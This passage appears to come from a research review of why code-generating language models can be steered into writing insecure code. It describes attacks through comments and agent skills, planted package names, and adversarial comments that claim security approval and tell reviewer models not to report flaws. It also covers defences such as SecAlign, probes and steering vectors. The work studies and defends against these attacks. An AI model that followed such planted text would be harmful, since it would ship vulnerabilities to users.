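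*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) cites a finding that SecAlign cut the success rate of prompt injection to about 0% without making the model less useful. This is good evidence that poor separation causes much of the problem in the systems tested. The method's effect on code models is less clear. Munir and colleagues recommend all three methods for code but did not apply them to any of their ten models, and none of the steering experiments described so far compares a code model before and after such training.

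Code is also a hard case for this kind of training. A comment in an imported file may record a convention that the assistant should follow, and a to-do comment in the user's own file is an instruction even though it is part of the data. Skills are harder still because, as Liu and colleagues point out, agents load them as trusted guidance. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still treat an attacker's passage in a skill as an instruction, so the high success rates for packages named in skills don't depend on the model confusing the two.

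### Better instruction-following

Models that follow instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions. If so, instruction-tuned models should be easier to steer than base models, and the models that follow harmless instructions most reliably should be the easiest.

The first prediction failed in Munir and colleagues' three matched pairs, where the tuned versions were slightly harder to steer than their base models. The base models may have written the insecure function because it was the most likely continuation, not because they were following instructions. In public code, a comment describing a function often comes just before that function.

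The second prediction has some support. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model adopted planted packages most often, and two GPT models followed direct instructions to write insecure code far more often than two small open-weight models did. But stronger models are also better at writing working code, which can by itself raise an attack's measured success. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they used size and specialisation as stand-ins for capability rather than measuring it directly. A better test would count how often each model follows harmless instructions in comments, such as a request to use polars, and compare that with how often attacks on it succeed.

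### Writing code and reviewing it

Thornton's experiment partly tests both explanations. If models treat a planted comment as a request, a comment telling a reviewer to ignore a flaw should work about as well as one telling a model to write a flaw. The models that follow instructions best should also be the easiest to mislead.

Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known weakness, and gave them to eight models to review. Thornton varied only the comments, not the code. The main adversarial comments contained invented ticket numbers, claims that a security team had approved the code, and instructions not to report the weakness. The table shows the results for the three open-weight models, all from 2024, that Thornton ran locally.

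| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 |

The five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the weaknesses without comments and 92% to 94% with adversarial comments. None of the eight changes was statistically significant.

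The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about eight. Thornton argues that the experiment could detect a change of five points, but that calculation assumes verdicts change in only one direction.

The scoring may also hide some successful attacks. A response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the weakness, and the adversarial comments could contain the same words. A model that repeated a comment's assurance that there was no SQL injection could get credit for finding one. Thornton found such repetition in one of 14 responses to more elaborate comments. The study also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that flagged all code as vulnerable would be rated perfectly robust.

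Thornton contrasts these results with success rates of 75% to 100% for comment attacks on code generation, but only the 75% figure comes from code generation. The 100% figure comes from a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. The studies used different models and tasks, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Reading tasks can also be vulnerable. Thornton cites *CodeCrash* (2025), which found that misleading text in code, including comments and variable names, lowered models' performance on code reasoning by 23.2% on average.

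Even so, the results suggest that models don't obey every planted sentence that looks like an instruction. The user's request probably matters. Thornton asked the models to find weaknesses, and the comments contradicted that request, whereas in Munir and colleagues' tasks the comment was the only description of what to write. Stating plainly which text is untrusted may also help. When the prompt told the commercial models to treat comments as untrusted, the number of weaknesses they missed only when adversarial comments were present fell from 14 to 4. Thornton did not try this warning on the three local models.

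The results are weaker evidence about the effect of instruction-following. The stronger models were no easier to mislead, but that might be because a model that follows instructions well obeyed the request to report flaws. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give one model the same file and comment twice, asking it once to complete the code and once to review it.

### How likely the target already was

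Some targets may need only a small push because the model often writes them anyway. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of any target by the same factor K:

p₁/(1 − p₁) = K · p₀/(1 − p₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the target's probabilities before and after the attack. In the invented polars example, K was 36. The same factor would raise the probability of an insecure habit from 30% to 94%, but an invented package name that normally appears once in 22,000 responses would reach only 0.16%.

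Several studies suggest that models have insecure tendencies of this kind. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that access-control flaws became steadily more common as requests got vaguer, but injection flaws were less common with fairly vague requests (27.12%) than with the two clearest kinds. The researchers suggest that a clear request leads the model to build a query in the most direct way, by joining strings together, which is insecure.

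*Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently left out overflow checks when allocating memory in C, and that explicit instructions to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on those tasks. The researchers blame the training data, since most public C code lacks such checks.

A model can also be harder to steer toward a weakness if it already habitually writes the secure version. According to *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), models were most reliable at repairing weaknesses that have one standard fix, such as a parameterized database query. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that most of its 20 models usually avoided SQL injection but often wrote operating-system command injections. This may help explain why SQL injection was the hardest of the five weaknesses to induce in *Poison with Style*, although that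 paper attributed the result to Qwen's safety training.

These studies infer the habits from the models' outputs. They did not test the cause directly by changing how often a pattern appeared in the training data and retraining a model.

The package experiments show that a target's original probability isn't enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would almost never write either a meaningless package name or a misspelling of requests unprompted, but when a skill merely mentioned the package, it adopted the meaningless name far more often than the misspelling. Once a name is in the context window, the model can copy it, and the main obstacle may be a familiar name that looks almost the same. The factor K therefore depends on the target and its closest competitor as well as on the attack. With open weights, a researcher could measure K by recording the probability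 of many targets with and without the same planted text.

### Code that doesn't look harmful

Munir and colleagues argue that planted instructions succeed because insecure code looks too ordinary to trigger a refusal. If so, models should often refuse when the request names the weakness, and removing a model's refusal training should barely affect how often a plain comment succeeds.

The evidence fits this explanation but is thin. Munir and colleagues compared a direct request with a to-do comment in only one example, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Carleo and colleagues did get refusals when they named the weakness, but they also asked models to make safe code vulnerable, so the name wasn't the only difference. Base models, which have had no refusal training, were only slightly easier to steer than tuned ones, as expected if this explanation is right.

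None of these studies described the same insecure function both by name and in neutral terms, or repeated the attack with the model's refusals suppressed. Even if the explanation is right, it only covers why the model doesn't refuse, not why it follows the comment or why one ordinary-looking weakness is easier to induce than another.

### Recognising a weakness and still writing it

The last explanation is that models have the knowledge to avoid a weakness but don't use it when they write code. In *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (2026), Sandoval and colleagues studied six types of weakness in code written by five models from three architecture families. The models wrote insecure code but correctly identified and explained the weakness when asked about it directly.

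*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026), a blog post about this work, describes a proposed mechanism in which the model's early layers represent the risky pattern, but this signal has no effect through the middle of the network. In the final layer, the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs the signal. The researchers built a steering vector for each weakness to strengthen the signal there. In the best case, insecure code fell by 74%, which would take a rate of 50% down to 13%. There was little loss of general code quality.

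This directly tests whether internal security signals can affect the code. Other work suggests the failure is not always in the final layer. Yan and Yao (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell safe code from vulnerable code in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were 71% to 87% accurate. They worked best at layers 9 to 11 of 32 for four weaknesses, and at the final layer only for poor certificate checks.

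A signal that a probe can read may still have no effect on the output, so Yan and Yao also tried adding a vector at layer 10. This lowered the share of outputs with cross-site scripting vulnerabilities from 54.9% to 23.5%, but it also lowered the share of correct outputs from 90.2% to 74.5%. An added vector may be much stronger than the model's own signal, so this doesn't prove that the natural signal at layer 10 affects the output. It does show that an intervention well before the final layer can reduce the vulnerability.

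In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that clues about vulnerabilities are spread across layers and can become harder to detect near the output. Their training method, which draws on several layers, raised the share of secure and correct programs by an average of 11.9% over strong alternatives on five code models. These findings fit the idea that models lose security information late in the computation, but not that one layer is responsible. Sandoval says it is an open question whether the single-layer result holds across architectures and sizes.

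Wendlinger and colleagues compared models' activations during generation with their security vector and concluded that the models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it. But the activations could match the insecure side of the vector just because the model has already written insecure code, so the match alone doesn't show that the model could have avoided the flaw.

*SecReason* (2026) gave models a security-hardened prompt on tasks where they had previously written insecure programs. In 72% of the 187 runs that still produced insecure code, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning. Specific warnings helped more than the hardened prompt. The study's own method, which gives warnings while the model writes, produced the most programs that were both working and secure. Giving the same warnings afterwards came within six percentage points of that result.

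In *Broken by Default*, models found 70 of 89 flaws (78.7%) when reviewing code, but asking for secure code beforehand improved results by only four percentage points on average. However, asking whether code is vulnerable is a strong hint, and a high detection rate means less if a model also flags secure code.

Some models lack the knowledge to recognize insecure code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B missed 47% of the weaknesses in Thornton's uncommented programs. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not accurately identify weaknesses in model-written code. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* found that models worse at classifying vulnerabilities also tended to write more of them. Sandoval's claim that insecure code doesn't come from a lack of knowledge is therefore too broad, especially for small open-weight models.

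The gap between recognising insecure code and writing secure code explains ordinary insecure code better than it explains steering. If the gap also makes models easier to steer, strengthening the security signal should make planted instructions fail more often. The steering results above come from ordinary tasks, and Sandoval says it is still unclear how well the vectors would work against inputs designed to evade them.

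### Decisions before the first token

A model may settle on insecure code at different points for different weaknesses. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to the prompts in CWEval, which tests whether programs work and are secure. They mainly tested CodeLlama-70B (2024), DeepSeek-Coder-33B (2023) and Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025), using greedy decoding.

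Changing a single character sometimes made secure code vulnerable. In one case, replacing a comma with a letter led DeepSeek-Coder to omit the check that kept an archive's files inside the intended folder. Overall, the changes harmed security more often than they improved it. Usually only a few of the 18 changes tried at each position had an effect, so the exact change often mattered.

The changes contained no malicious instruction, so some models must assign nearly equal probability to secure and insecure code on these tasks. This fits the explanation based on prior probability. It also means that planted text can sometimes produce a weakness just by disturbing the prompt, as random renaming did in *NameTrap*.

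The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted whether the program would be both working and secure. The measure of success was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the probe ranks a random good case above a random bad one:

AUC = P( s(x₊) > s(x₋) )

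Here, s is the probe's score, x₊ is a prompt that leads to a working and secure program, and x₋ is one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table shows some of the 18 weaknesses, with the mean for each group of nine.

| Input handling | AUC | Insecure defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | Broken AES encryption | 0.761 |
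| SQL injection | 0.780 | Predictable salt | 0.698 |
| Path traversal | 0.749 | Unsafe temporary file | 0.690 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA encryption key | 0.584 |
| **Mean of group** | **0.753** | **Mean of group** | **0.674** |

The probes ranked about 75 of every 100 pairs correctly for input handling and 67 for insecure defaults. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the overall shape of a function early, including whether it checks the input. The model may set a single argument, such as a key length, only when it reaches that point in the code.

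The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the weaknesses into those groups by hand. If they did so after seeing the AUCs, the p-value overstates how certain the pattern is. The probes also did about as well at predicting whether a program worked as at predicting whether it was both working and secure, so part of the signal may reflect whether the code works rather than whether it is secure.

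Sternfeld and colleagues propose a direct test that they did not run. Probes trained on activations during generation should predict insecure defaults much better than probes at the end of the prompt, but should be only slightly better for input handling. If so, an attacker who wants a weak cipher mode might do best with text that affects the model as it writes that argument, whereas one who wants a check left out would have to influence the model's plan for the whole function.

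### Tested, consistent and conjectured

The table sorts the explanations by how directly researchers have tested the proposed cause.

| Explanation | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning makes models obey planted comments | Tested, not supported | Three matched pairs of base and tuned models |
| Internal security signals are too weak to control the code | Tested on ordinary tasks, partly supported | Steering reduced insecure code, but not in tests under attack |
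| Models don't separate instructions from data | Consistent with the data on code | SecAlign's reported results, but comments had little effect on reviewers |
| Better instruction-followers are easier to steer | Consistent with some data | Larger models adopted planted packages more often, but also write better code |
| Familiar code needs less of a push | Consistent with the data | Insecure habits and the failure of some misspelled names |
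| Insecure code doesn't trigger refusal | Consistent with the data | Few refusals unless the request names the weakness |
| Models settle structure early and single arguments late | Conjectured | A difference between probes, with the decisive test not yet run |

Claims about attention and loss surfaces are also conjectures. Thornton suggests that security terms in adversarial comments may help the reviewer by activating "security-relevant attention", but he did not measure attention. Most of the apparent improvement came from testing the more elaborate comments on 30 easier programs. Tan and colleagues' claim that larger models have a more complicated loss surface is also untested.
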